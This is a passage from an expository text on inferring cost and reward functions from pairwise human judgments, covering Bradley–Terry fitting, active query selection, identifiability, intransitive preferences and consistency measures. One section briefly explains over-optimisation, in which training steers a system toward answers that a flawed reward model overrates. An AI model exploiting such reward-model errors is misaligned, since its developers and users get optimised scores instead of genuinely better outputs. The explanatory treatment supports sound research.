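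Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer, in *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, give a theoretical reason for wanting a large margin. If a cost function orders $t$ training pairs correctly, then with probability $1-\delta$ it orders new pairs from the same source wrongly at a rate of at most

$$\frac{2}{t}\left(k\log_2\frac{8et}{k}\,\log_2(32t)+\log_2\frac{8t}{\delta}\right),$$

where $k$ measures how flexibly the chosen family of functions can order items while keeping a given margin. A larger margin allows a smaller $k$. The bound is very loose, though. With $k=5$, $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 pairs, it comes to 1.84, which rules out nothing because no error rate exceeds 1. With 10,000 pairs it is still 0.29.

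Someone with a prior guess can use it directly. O'Shaughnessy and Davenport (2016), in *Localizing Users and Items from Paired Comparisons*, choose the ideal point that balances closeness to an initial estimate against violations of the judgments. This also gives an answer when the feasible set is unbounded. Without an initial estimate, they use the origin or the centre of the known items, which biases the answer towards the middle of the collection without any basis in the person's judgments.

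### Choosing the next question

The selection rules matter less as the feasible set shrinks, and how fast it shrinks depends on the questions. Asking about a pair with the difference vector (1, 1) wouldn't shrink it, since every remaining cost predicts the same answer. Asking the person to choose between 1 unit of grass and 1 of gravel halves the feasible interval for $w$, which runs from 1/3 to 2/3. If they prefer gravel, $w$ is between 1/2 and 2/3, and the next question should compare 5 units of grass with 7 of gravel, which cost the same at the midpoint, $w=7/12$. Five questions chosen this way narrow the interval's width from 0.33 to about 0.01.

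With more features, the feasible set is a many-sided region. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) uses a rule called volume removal, which picks the question that removes the most from the region when the answer is the less informative one. This optimizes only the next question. Finding the best questions overall is NP-hard, as *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) notes, but one-step rules work well in practice.

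When people make mistakes, volume removal can give its highest rating to a question that teaches nothing, such as a comparison of two identical items. An answer then doesn't eliminate weightings but multiplies each one's probability by the probability that weighting had assigned to the answer. If the items are identical, every weighting assigns each answer a probability of one half, so either answer removes half of the total. No question can be guaranteed to remove more, because the amounts removed by the two answers add up to the whole. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for such methods, reports that volume removal often shows people very similar motions.

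The usual replacement is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights from an answer. It is zero for identical items, because both answers are equally likely under every weighting. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found in simulations that questions chosen this way led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, and faster learning. Letting people answer "About Equal" helped both methods, but information gain still performed better. If the aim is a good route rather than accurate weights, one can instead choose questions by regret, which focuses on errors that would lead to bad behaviour.

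The benefit of choosing questions well is clearest when people judge items by their distance from an ideal item. Jamieson and Nowak, in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, ask a question only if the earlier answers don't already determine its answer. For $k$ items with $q$ known features, the average number of questions needed to find a person's full ranking is then proportional to $q\log k$. Random selection requires far more questions, because the ideal points that produce any one ranking form a region with at least $q$ boundaries. Each boundary belongs to one pair of items, and missing any of those pairs leaves a second ranking possible. With 50 items and five features, a random selection must include more than 1,060 of the 1,225 pairs to have an even chance of determining the ranking. About 17 trillion rankings are possible, so in principle 44 yes-or-no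 answers could distinguish them, although comparisons of two items may not divide the possibilities evenly enough to reach that minimum.

### Predicting choices without knowing the weights

Often the judgments come from a log of past behaviour, not from questions someone chose. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies what can be learned from such passive data if the person has a linear utility (a linear cost with the sign reversed) with non-negative weights that add up to 1. It considers two separate aims, predicting the answers to new pairs from the same source and recovering the weights.

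If people never make mistakes, predicting their judgments is feasible, and the number of judgments needed grows in proportion to the number of features and to the inverse of the acceptable error rate. But recovering the weights may be impossible, however many judgments there are. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik prove this with a source that only produces pairs in which one item is better on every feature. Non-negative weights already imply all the answers, so a program can predict them all, but the answers give no information about the weights' relative sizes. For example, if a delivery company's log only compared long routes with routes that are shorter on every surface, its cost function could predict every logged judgment and still have to guess when choosing between grass and gravel.

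Clicks on search results have a similar weakness. If a user clicks the first, third and seventh links, Joachims infers that the third is better than the second, and the seventh better than the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. All these judgments favour a link lower in the list over one above it, so a function that reversed the displayed list would fit them all.

If the experimenters can choose the pairs, they can recover the weights. The method of Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik is a binary search along each dimension of the feasible set, like the questions about grass and gravel above. The number of questions grows in proportion to $q\log(\sqrt{q}/\varepsilon)$, where $q$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed in the weights. With five features and an error of 0.01, that is roughly 30 questions. If people sometimes answer wrongly, the experimenters repeat each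 question and take the majority answer.

The result assumes that the experimenters can produce an item with any features they need. A street network may have no pair of routes with 5 units of grass and 7 of gravel, and writing a chatbot answer to such a specification is harder still. Binary search also leads to nearly tied pairs, which people judge least reliably.

Mistakes in the judgments can help identify the cost function. If people choose the worse item more often when the cost gap is small, and the exact relation is known, as in the Bradley–Terry model, then the share of wrong answers gives the size of the gap. Passive data can then determine the weights if the pairs vary enough.

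### What an order leaves open

Suppose a person's judgments rank three routes, A, B and C, from best to worst. Costs of 1, 2 and 3 fit these judgments, but so do 1, 2 and 100, or 1, 2.9 and 3, because any increasing transformation of a cost function leaves all comparisons unchanged. More judgments about A, B and C can't determine which set to use. All three sets give the same best route, but they can disagree when an outcome is uncertain. Suppose the robot can either take B or try a shortcut that is equally likely to be as good as A, if a gate is open, or as bad as C, if it is closed. Under the first set, the shortcut's average cost is 2, the same as B's. Under the second, it is 50.5, so B is much better. Under the third, it is 2 and B's is 2.9, so the shortcut is better.

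If we assume a linear cost, the weights fix every cost gap up to a common scale. Similarly, Greco and colleagues note that one may only stretch all the parts of an additive function by the same factor and shift each by a constant. Both limits come from requiring the function to be a sum. If $J$ is a linear cost, $e^J$ puts all items in the same order but can give the opposite answer about the shortcut. To find out which is right, one has to ask people about risky options or about how much better one item is than another.

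The same gap matters when one choice has to serve many cases. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) describes a language model as a set of strategies for answering queries and a rule that assigns each query to a strategy. Training on human feedback improves the rule. There are far more queries than the model can tell apart, so it can't always use the best strategy for each one, and a good rule has to do well on average.

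An example modelled on theirs has three queries that the system can't distinguish:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Strategy C is the best choice overall, although it never comes first. If its value were 0.1 each time instead of 0.9, its total would be 0.3 and A would be the best choice. The ranking for each query is the same in both cases, so a method that uses only rankings must choose the same strategy in both, and that choice will be wrong in at least one.

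Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that this can happen with any model and any training method, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. For any model with $m$ strategies, some set of values exists under which the trained model does worse than the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{m}$.

A case with 100 strategies shows where the square root comes from. The queries fall into ten equal groups that the model can't tell apart, and a different strategy ranks first in each. Under any method, the model uses at least one of those ten favourites no more than a tenth of the time. That favourite could be worth 1 in its own group, where everything else is worth almost nothing, while all strategies are worth about 0.01 in the other nine groups. Always using it would then give an average of 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109, whereas the trained model gets at most 0.01 + 0.009 = 0.019,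 nearly six times less.

This worst case doesn't show that typical training loses so much. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi do give evidence that pairwise comparisons put one real strategy at a disadvantage. They took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one of which included backtracking, where the model stops to revise its earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human judge, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Each of these choices is sensible, because both answers were right and one was shorter. But backtracking helps on problems where the direct approach would have failed, and comparisons between two correct answers don't measure that benefit. A human panel might judge differently from Gemini.

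A few numerical judgments can be enough to limit the loss. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a result from voting theory that, in an ordinary election, a number of judgments proportional to $\log^2 m$ keeps the loss within a constant factor. Error rates can also indicate strength, as in the Bradley–Terry model, but only if we know how error rates depend on strength. Under another version of that model, in which the chance of winning is proportional to an item's value, the possible loss grows in proportion to $m$.

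### Searching for the best item

Kingston and Egerstedt wanted to use the fitted cost to find the best conceivable apple. None of the five measurements with positive weights can be negative, so under their linear cost the apple that most resembles an orange would be black, stemless and as narrow as possible, unlike any apple the audience saw.

This happens with any linear cost. Changing a feature in the direction that lowers the cost lowers it by the same amount at every step, so the search stops only at the limits of what is possible. If each feature can vary independently within a range, the best item has every feature at one end of its range, and only the sign of the feature's weight determines which end. The small weight on hue therefore moves the apple's hue to an extreme, just as the large weight on green does for green. When the items are routes between two fixed points, the street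 map sets sensible limits, but there may be no such limits for motions or text. Kingston and Egerstedt moved to metric costs partly because a linear cost has no unique minimum, although the change didn't solve the problem for the amoebas.

Searching also magnifies errors in the weights. Suppose the fitted weights are 1/2 for each surface, while the person's true weights are 0.4 on grass and 0.6 on gravel. The robot finds detours that replace 10 units of grass with 9 of gravel. Each detour lowers the fitted cost by 0.5 but raises the true cost by 1.4, so ten of them lower the fitted cost by 5 and raise the true cost by 14. Checking the fitted cost against the two original judgments would not reveal the mistake, because both costs fit them.

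In AI training the same problem is called over-optimisation, and Zhao, Dai and Awasthi list it among the commonly observed failures of learning from preferences. A reward model can be accurate on the answers that people compared but wrong about the unusual answers it scores highest, and training steers the system towards those answers. Developers therefore usually penalise the system for moving far from the model they started with. This keeps its answers close to the kind that people judged, but it also limits how much the system can improve.

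Another safeguard is to make only changes that are improvements under every cost function that fits the judgments. The robot would then replace 10 units of grass with at most 5 of gravel, the rate in the person's first judgment. It would avoid the bad detours, but it would also refuse to replace 10 units of grass with 6 of gravel, which this person would welcome.

Asking about the items the search finds is often better. If the robot's owner compares 10 units of grass with 9 of gravel and prefers the grass, $w$ must be below 9/19, or about 0.47. That one answer rules out the equal weights and ends the detours. New judgments like this correct the weights, but they still only rank the items. The theorem of Zhao, Dai and Awasthi applies even when people judge new answers throughout training.

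## Fitting judgments that contradict one another

Suppose a researcher asks the delivery robot's owner ten times, with other questions in between, whether 1 unit of gravel is better than 1 unit of grass. The owner picks gravel seven times and grass three times. These answers form a cycle of two arrows, so no cost function fits them all. Discarding the three answers for grass would break the cycle, but it would also erase the difference between this owner and one who picks gravel every time.

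Another option is to keep all the answers and penalise each violated judgment by the size of the violation. The ranking support vector machine adds a penalty of $\max(0, 1-d)$ for each judgment, where $d$ is the cost gap in favour of the preferred item. Now let $d$ be the cost of grass minus the cost of gravel. For $d$ between −1 and 1, the total penalty for the ten answers is $7(1-d)+3(1+d)=10-4d$, which is lowest at $d=1$. If we ignore the term that keeps the weights small, a split of 99 to 1 also gives $d=1$, so the fitted gap doesn't reflect how divided the answers were. Kingston and Egerstedt's program minimises only the worst violation, so the number of answers on each side has no effect. If these are the only judgments, it puts the ideal item midway between the two routes, which makes them tie even when the split is 99 to 1.

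### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model uses the split to measure the gap. Each item $a$ has a score $s(a)$, which is its cost with the sign reversed, and the probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ over } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(a)-s(b))}}.$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, two items with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being picked. The higher-scoring item has a 73 per cent chance if the gap is 1, and 95 per cent if the gap is 3. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 to estimate what he called playing strengths, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). The model also follows from assuming that people err by adding a random disturbance to each score, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and then picking the item with the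 larger total.

Rearranging the formula gives the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other:

$$\log\frac{P(a \text{ over } b)}{P(b \text{ over } a)}=s(a)-s(b).$$

To fit the model, one chooses the scores that make the observed answers most probable. This is the same as minimising the loss

$$\sum_{(a,b)}\log\left(1+e^{-(s(a)-s(b))}\right)$$

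over all judgments of $a$ over $b$. For the owner's ten answers, the best gap is $\log(7/3)\approx 0.85$. For a split of 99 to 1 it is 4.6. A badly violated judgment adds roughly the size of the violation to the loss, much as in the support vector machine. But a satisfied judgment also adds a little, and that amount keeps shrinking as the gap widens.

The scores contain more information than a ranking. Doubling them all preserves the order but changes the predicted probabilities. Only adding the same constant to every score leaves the model unchanged. The extra information depends on assuming that the probabilities follow this particular curve.

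If the cost is linear with weights $\rho$, the gap for a judgment with difference vector $v$ is $\rho\cdot v$, and fitting the model is logistic regression on the difference vectors. Training a chatbot's reward model minimises the same loss, but a neural network computes the score from the prompt and the answer.

### When scores can reproduce the probabilities

Scores can reproduce the exact probability of every answer if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared items. Xing (2026) proves this in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, assuming that comparisons connect all the items and that no probability is 0 or 1. A cycle can follow a comparison in either direction, but following it in reverse flips the sign of its log-odds.

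The condition is necessary because the scores cancel around a cycle, just as costs do. To show that it is also sufficient, we can give one item a score of 0 and every other item the sum of the log-odds along some path of comparisons from it to the first item. If two paths gave different sums, going out along one and back along the other would make a closed route with a non-zero total, and some cycle within that route would break the condition. So every path gives the same sum, and the difference between the scores of any two compared items equals their log-odds.

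Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, compare consistent judgments to exchange rates. If every good can be traded for every other, each good has a single price exactly when nobody can profit by trading one good for a second, the second for a third, and the third back for the first. Similarly, if people have compared every pair of items, checking each group of three is enough to find out whether the judgments contradict one another. If some pairs are missing, this check can miss contradictions. For example, if people compare four items only in a ring, no three items have all been compared with each other, so there is nothing to check, but the log-odds around the ring may still not sum to zero.

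*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses an example in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3. The log-odds of each preference is $\log 2$, so the three sum to $3\log 2\approx 2.08$. Score differences around a cycle always sum to zero, so no scores can reproduce these log-odds. If people compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three items the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair.

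Now suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.6. All three majorities agree with the ranking A, B, C. But the odds of A over B and of B over C are both 1.5, so the model's odds of A over C must be $1.5^2=2.25$, which is a probability of 0.69. No scores reproduce all three probabilities. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit keeps the ranking but gives probabilities of 0.57 for A over B and B over C, and 0.63 for A over C.

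*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) defines three conditions between these two demands. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. *Weak* stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time. *Moderate* stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the lower of those two rates, and *strong* at least as often as the higher. The weak condition is enough for a ranking that agrees with every majority. The probabilities of 0.6 satisfy even the strong condition but still don't fit the model.

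The model is this restrictive because, as Fang and colleagues note, $n$ items have $n(n-1)/2$ pair probabilities but only $n-1$ free scores. For ten items, 9 scores have to reproduce 45 probabilities. Small departures from the model are hard to detect, however. In the example with probabilities of 0.6, the log-odds around the cycle sum to 0.41, and with 100 answers per pair the standard error of that sum is about 0.35. Putting the sum two standard errors from zero takes roughly 300 answers per pair.

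### Why consistent judgments have no best fit

If the owner picks gravel all ten times, widening the gap always makes the answers more probable, so no finite gap is best. The same is true of any acyclic set of judgments when each item has its own free score. So the judgments that a cost function can fit perfectly are exactly those for which Bradley–Terry scores move apart without limit.

Each judgment can be drawn as an arrow from the preferred item to the rejected one. If comparisons connect all the items, a finite best fit exists if and only if every item can be reached from every other by following the arrows. If item B can't be reached from item D, then D and the items reachable from it form a group that leaves out B. No item in this group was ever preferred to an item outside it. Lowering all the group's scores by the same amount therefore makes no judgment less probable and some more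 probable, so the loss has no minimum.

Conversely, suppose every item can be reached from every other. With $K$ judgments, equal scores give a loss of $K\log 2$. If the sorted scores had a gap larger than this between two neighbours, some arrow would lead from below the gap to above it. That violated judgment alone would add more than $K\log 2$ to the loss, so equal scores would be better. The best scores therefore lie within a limited range, and the loss has a minimum there.

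In the earlier example with five routes, adding the judgment D over B creates a cycle among B, C and D. A is never beaten, and E never beats another route. The fit gives B, C and D equal scores in the limit, while A's score rises forever and E's falls forever.

With a linear cost, the weights have no finite best value if some set of weights gives no difference vector a negative score and gives at least one a positive score. No weights do this for the three contradictory judgments about grass and gravel, whose difference vectors are (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1). If each judgment occurs once, the best weights are both zero. If the first two occur nine times each and the third once, the best weights are both 2.1. The model then gives each of the first two judgments a probability of 89 per cent, and the third, which preferred the longer trip, 1.5 per cent.

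The usual remedy for scores that grow without limit is *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for large values. Suppose the owner picks gravel ten times out of ten, and $d$ is the gap between the two scores. With a penalty of $0.1d^2$ the best gap is 2.8, and with $0.01d^2$ it is 4.7. The predicted probabilities of picking gravel are then 94 and 99 per cent. We can't tell from the ten answers which is closer to the truth, because the analyst's choice of penalty sets the size of the gap.

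Without a penalty, the result depends on how the training algorithm sends the weights towards infinity. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove that if some linear cost fits all the judgments, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit while their direction tends towards the maximum-margin one. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each step adds a sum of the difference vectors, each multiplied by the probability that the current model gives to the opposite answer. Those probabilities shrink exponentially as the gaps grow, so the judgments with the smallest gaps soon determine nearly all of the movement.

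For the judgments with difference vectors (2, −1) and (−2, 4), gradient descent therefore tends towards relative weights of 5/9 on grass and 4/9 on gravel, even though the fit doesn't explicitly require a large margin. Convergence is slow because the weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, doubles the weights and roughly halves the remaining error in their direction. Meanwhile, the loss on new judgments can rise even if the weights order more of them correctly, because any pair still in the wrong order adds more to the loss as the weights grow.

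Soudry and colleagues also cite an earlier result by Rosset and others that, as a penalty on the squared weights shrinks to zero, the fitted weights approach the same direction. A penalty of fixed size generally gives a different direction, as does a training algorithm such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

### What the fit returns when the model is wrong

If the log-odds around some cycle don't sum to zero, the program still returns scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what these scores mean in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*. If people prefer $a$ to $b$ with true probability $p$ and the model predicts $q$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence

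$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

measures how far apart the two are, and it is zero only when they are equal. Pukdee and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, fitting the model minimises the average of this divergence over all pairs, weighted by how often people compared each pair. In this sense the fit is a projection, the closest set of probabilities that the model can represent.

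Because of this weighting, the choice of questions can change the ranking even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose each preference in the cycle has probability 2/3, and researchers ask about A and B, and about B and C, ten times as often as about C and A. The best fit then ranks A first, B second and C third. It predicts that people prefer A to C 74 per cent of the time, but they actually do so 33 per cent of the time. If A and B were the pair researchers rarely asked about, B would rank first. If B and C were that pair, C would rank first.

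Pukdee and colleagues also describe data for which the model is exactly right. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the preferred answer in each training pair comes from one source and the rejected answer from another, independently of each other. Let $p_+(y)$ and $p_-(y)$ be the probabilities that the two sources produce answer $y$. The odds that $y$ is the preferred answer in a pair with $y'$ are

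$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y')\,p_-(y)},$$

so the model holds with the score $\log\bigl(p_+(y)/p_-(y)\bigr)$. For any probabilities that the model can represent, some pair of sources would produce them.

A developer can make the preferred and rejected answers independent by taking the preferred ones from a strong chatbot and the rejected ones from a weak chatbot. The score then only measures how much more often the strong chatbot gives an answer than the weak one does, so an answer that both give equally often scores zero, however good it is. Independence fails if someone produces the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues treat such a failure as a warning that the model may be wrong, though they acknowledge that independence is hard to test for data as complex as text.

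In a simulation, they trained on two sets of artificial preferences that have the same closest Bradley–Terry scores. The model could represent the first set exactly but not the second. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the common target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second. The error for the second set was still falling slowly, but the theory implies it can't reach zero.

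Accuracy with limited data also depends on how well the comparisons connect the items. If only a few judgments link two groups of items, a finite best fit may exist while the gap between the groups remains very uncertain. Pukdee and colleagues extend this idea to comparisons of text. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested them on general instructions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Two data sets that focus on safety had large score gaps but poor connectivity to the test pairs, and models trained on them ordered 74 and 75 per cent of the test pairs correctly. SHP, which had smaller gaps and much better connectivity, reached 78 per cent. UltraFeedback reached 82 per cent, with somewhat lower connectivity than SHP but the largest gaps. Another reward model supplied the correct answers, so the test doesn't directly measure agreement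 with people.

Dong and colleagues divide the loss from predicting the wrong probabilities into two parts. One part comes from items that the features fail to distinguish, and the other from cycles among items they do distinguish. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing more cycles, so Dong and colleagues argue that features can be too rich.

However, Dong and colleagues' three-item example doesn't show that richer features increase the total loss. The best prediction is 50 per cent for every pair whether or not the features distinguish A from C, so distinguishing them just moves the loss from the first part to the second. More generally, a cost function can ignore a feature, so adding one can't raise the lowest achievable loss. In experiments on data including joke ratings and sushi rankings, they often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate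 number of dimensions. If the larger sets of features kept every distinction made by the smaller ones, the rise in loss beyond that number must have come from imperfect fitting.

### When the fit reverses the considered ranking

A Bradley–Terry fit can put two items in the wrong order even when every majority is right. Suppose three answers to a question, A, B and C, are in that order of quality, and that people compare each pair 100 times:

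| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 | – | 88 | 128 |
| C | 40 | 12 | – | 52 |

A beats both B and C, but the model ranks B first, with scores of about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. At the best fit, each item's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number. If people compare all pairs equally often, an item with a higher score has more expected wins, so the scores follow the order of total wins. B wins so often against C that it has more total wins than A, despite its losses to A.

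These numbers follow an example by Xing, who explains such patterns by the limits of people's attention. In Xing's model, the log-odds for a pair are

$$\eta+\beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality that the person would see after full consideration, $\beta$ is how much attention the difference gets, and $\eta$ is a bias towards one answer for some other reason, such as its position or format. In the example, A, B and C have considered qualities of 2, 1 and 0. Perhaps C contains a mistake that is obvious next to B, which goes through the same calculation line by line, but hard to spot next to A, which uses a different method. The comparison of B with C then has a much larger $\beta$ than that of A with C.

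If $\beta$ is the same for every pair and there is no bias, the model recovers the considered qualities up to a common factor. If $\beta$ varies, the log-odds around a cycle generally don't sum to zero. The resulting error comes from the projection, not the sampling, so more answers to the same mix of questions can't correct it, but a different mix can. For example, if people compared A with B 150 times and the other pairs 100 times, the fit would put A first.

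The cycle condition doesn't detect every distortion. Suppose people favour concise answers, so that each answer has a fixed bonus for conciseness and the bias for a pair is the difference between the two bonuses. The log-odds then satisfy the condition, and the fitted qualities include the bonuses. Xing also proves that for any set of considered qualities, some combination of attention and bias explains the observed probabilities. An even split can therefore mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious flaw nobody noticed.

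Low attention also makes each answer less informative. If people pick the better of two items 52.5 per cent of the time, Xing's lower bound implies that identifying it with a 5 per cent error rate takes at least 324 answers. Halving their attention raises this to 1,296. Response times might help to tell the cases apart. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between tilted bars, and found that they took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But the experimenters had put those differences in plain view, whereas a flaw in a chatbot's answer can be hidden.

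### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Jiang and colleagues showed how to split a set of log-odds into a part that comes from scores and a part that circulates around cycles, which is called a *Hodge decomposition*. Least squares finds the scores whose differences are closest to the log-odds, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. Those differences are the first part, and the remainder is the cyclic part. The cyclic part can be pictured as a flow along the arrows, with equal amounts entering and leaving each item.

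With three equally weighted pairs, the cyclic part must be the same on every step around the cycle. One therefore adds up the three log-odds and subtracts a third of the total from each. In the example above, the probabilities of 60, 88 and 60 per cent correspond to log-odds of about 0.4 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C and 0.4 for A over C. Going around the cycle reverses the last one, so the total is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, and the cyclic part is 0.67 on each step:

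| Step | Log-odds | Cyclic part | Ranking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.40 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| B over C | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| C over A | −0.40 | 0.67 | −1.07 |

The ranking part sums to zero around the cycle, so it comes from scores: 1.33 for B, 1.07 for A and 0 for C. These scores put B above A, although the judgments favour A, because removing the cyclic part subtracts 0.67 from A's log-odds over B, which were only 0.40. The two parts are at right angles, so their sums of squares add up to that of the original log-odds. The cyclic part accounts for 31 per cent of this total. Its share is 11 per cent for the probabilities of 0.6 that agreed with one ranking, and 100 per cent for the cycle of 2/3 probabilities.

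These scores differ slightly from the Bradley–Terry scores of 1.11 and 0.98, because least squares compares log-odds and Bradley–Terry compares probabilities. Xing shows that the two methods give nearly the same scores when all the probabilities are close to one half. Okahara and colleagues note that, with win-or-lose data, the methods don't always give the same scores, even when the set of comparisons is perfectly balanced.

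A least-squares problem is easy to solve, unlike finding the fewest judgments to discard, and the larger the cyclic part, the less the ranking can be trusted. Where the cycles occur also matters. Jiang and colleagues imagine a panel of gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The cycles are then confined to groups of similar items, so the ranking of the groups is reliable even though the ranking within each group isn't.

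Xing applied the decomposition to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Without ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes, the data covered 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2 per cent of the total. Random variation in the votes creates some cycles even if the Bradley–Terry model is true. In 2,000 simulations from a fitted model, the cyclic part averaged 2.5 per cent, and the probability of a share as large as the real one was 0.008.

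The departure from the model is therefore probably real, but it is small. The best scores lose about 0.0034 bits per vote, while a single vote can carry up to one bit. The result also depends on how one treats ties, which made up 31 per cent of the original comparisons. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each chatbot, the probability rose to 0.06. Limited attention is one possible cause, but pooling the votes of many people on many prompts can also create cycles.

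## How consistent human judgments are

The Chatbot Arena votes contained only slightly more cycles than chance would produce, but they combined the answers of many people. To measure a single judge's consistency, researchers usually ask the judge to compare every pair in a set of items once, then count the *cyclic triples*, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. When every pair has been compared, counting triples is enough to detect any inconsistency, because the judgment between two non-adjacent items in a longer cycle always completes a shorter one.

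### Counting cyclic triples

Kendall and Babington Smith found a way to count these triples without inspecting each one, which Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) use in *Can LLMs Rank?*. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others, and in a cyclic triple none does. An item with $s_i$ wins beats both others in $s_i(s_i-1)/2$ triples. Subtracting these from the total number of triples leaves the cyclic ones:

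$$T=\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6}-\sum_i \frac{s_i(s_i-1)}{2}.$$

The *coefficient of consistency* compares this count with the largest one possible for $n$ items:

$$\zeta = 1-\frac{T}{T_{\max}}, \qquad T_{\max}=\frac{n(n^2-1)}{24}\ \text{(odd } n)\quad\text{or}\quad \frac{n(n^2-4)}{24}\ \text{(even } n).$$

It is 1 if there are no cycles and 0 if there are as many as possible.

In the earlier example of five routes, the ten judgments follow alphabetical order except for E over A. The routes have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, so $T=10-(3+3+1)=3$. The maximum for five items is 5, so the coefficient is 0.4, which is low given that changing one answer would make the judgments consistent. If the only exception had been C over A, there would have been one cyclic triple and a coefficient of 0.8. If it had been B over A, there would have been no cyclic triples.

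The number of cycles depends on how far apart the misplaced items are, as well as on the number of mistakes. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an extreme example with 102 items in order. Reversing one judgment between items two places apart creates one cycle, while reversing the judgment between the first and last items creates 100.

Random answers provide a baseline. The three comparisons among three items can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a judge who flips a coin makes a quarter of triples cyclic on average. With five items, this gives an average coefficient of 0.5, which is higher than the 0.4 in the example. About 12 per cent of coin-flippers would produce no cycles. With ten items, the chance of this falls to about one in 10 million, so a test of consistency needs more than a handful of items.

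In large sets, a quarter is also roughly the highest share of triples that can be cyclic, so the coefficient is about $1-4r$, where $r$ is the share of cyclic triples. A judge with cycles in 10 per cent of triples has a coefficient of about 0.6, so calling the judge "90 per cent consistent" overstates their consistency.

All this assumes that the judge has compared every pair. If each pair is compared with probability $p$, independently of the others, then on average only a share $p^3$ of the triples is complete, meaning that all three of their pairs have been compared. When $p$ is 40 per cent, that share is 6.4 per cent. The 32 chatbots in Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena form 496 pairs, of which 74 had enough votes to include. If those 74 had been a random selection, only about 16 of the 4,960 triples would have been complete. A data set can therefore look free of cycles because the third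 pair in a triple was never compared.

The share of cycles among the complete triples is still an unbiased estimate if the pairs were chosen independently of the answers. Pokharel and colleagues simulated a judge of 30 items with a coefficient of 0.86. Estimates from only a fifth of the comparisons averaged close to 0.86 but varied more.

A high coefficient doesn't show that the judge would give the same answers tomorrow. Someone who made up a new random ranking every day would score 1 each time. Testing whether preferences are stable requires asking the same questions repeatedly.

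### Tversky's gambles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published an experiment that did this, with gambles designed to produce cycles. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, describe its design and later reanalyses. Tversky used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
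| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize. He expected the same people to notice the larger difference between a and e and choose the gamble with the better chance of winning. Such a person uses a threshold, like the participant in the kidney interviews who considered dependents only when the years of life gained were close.

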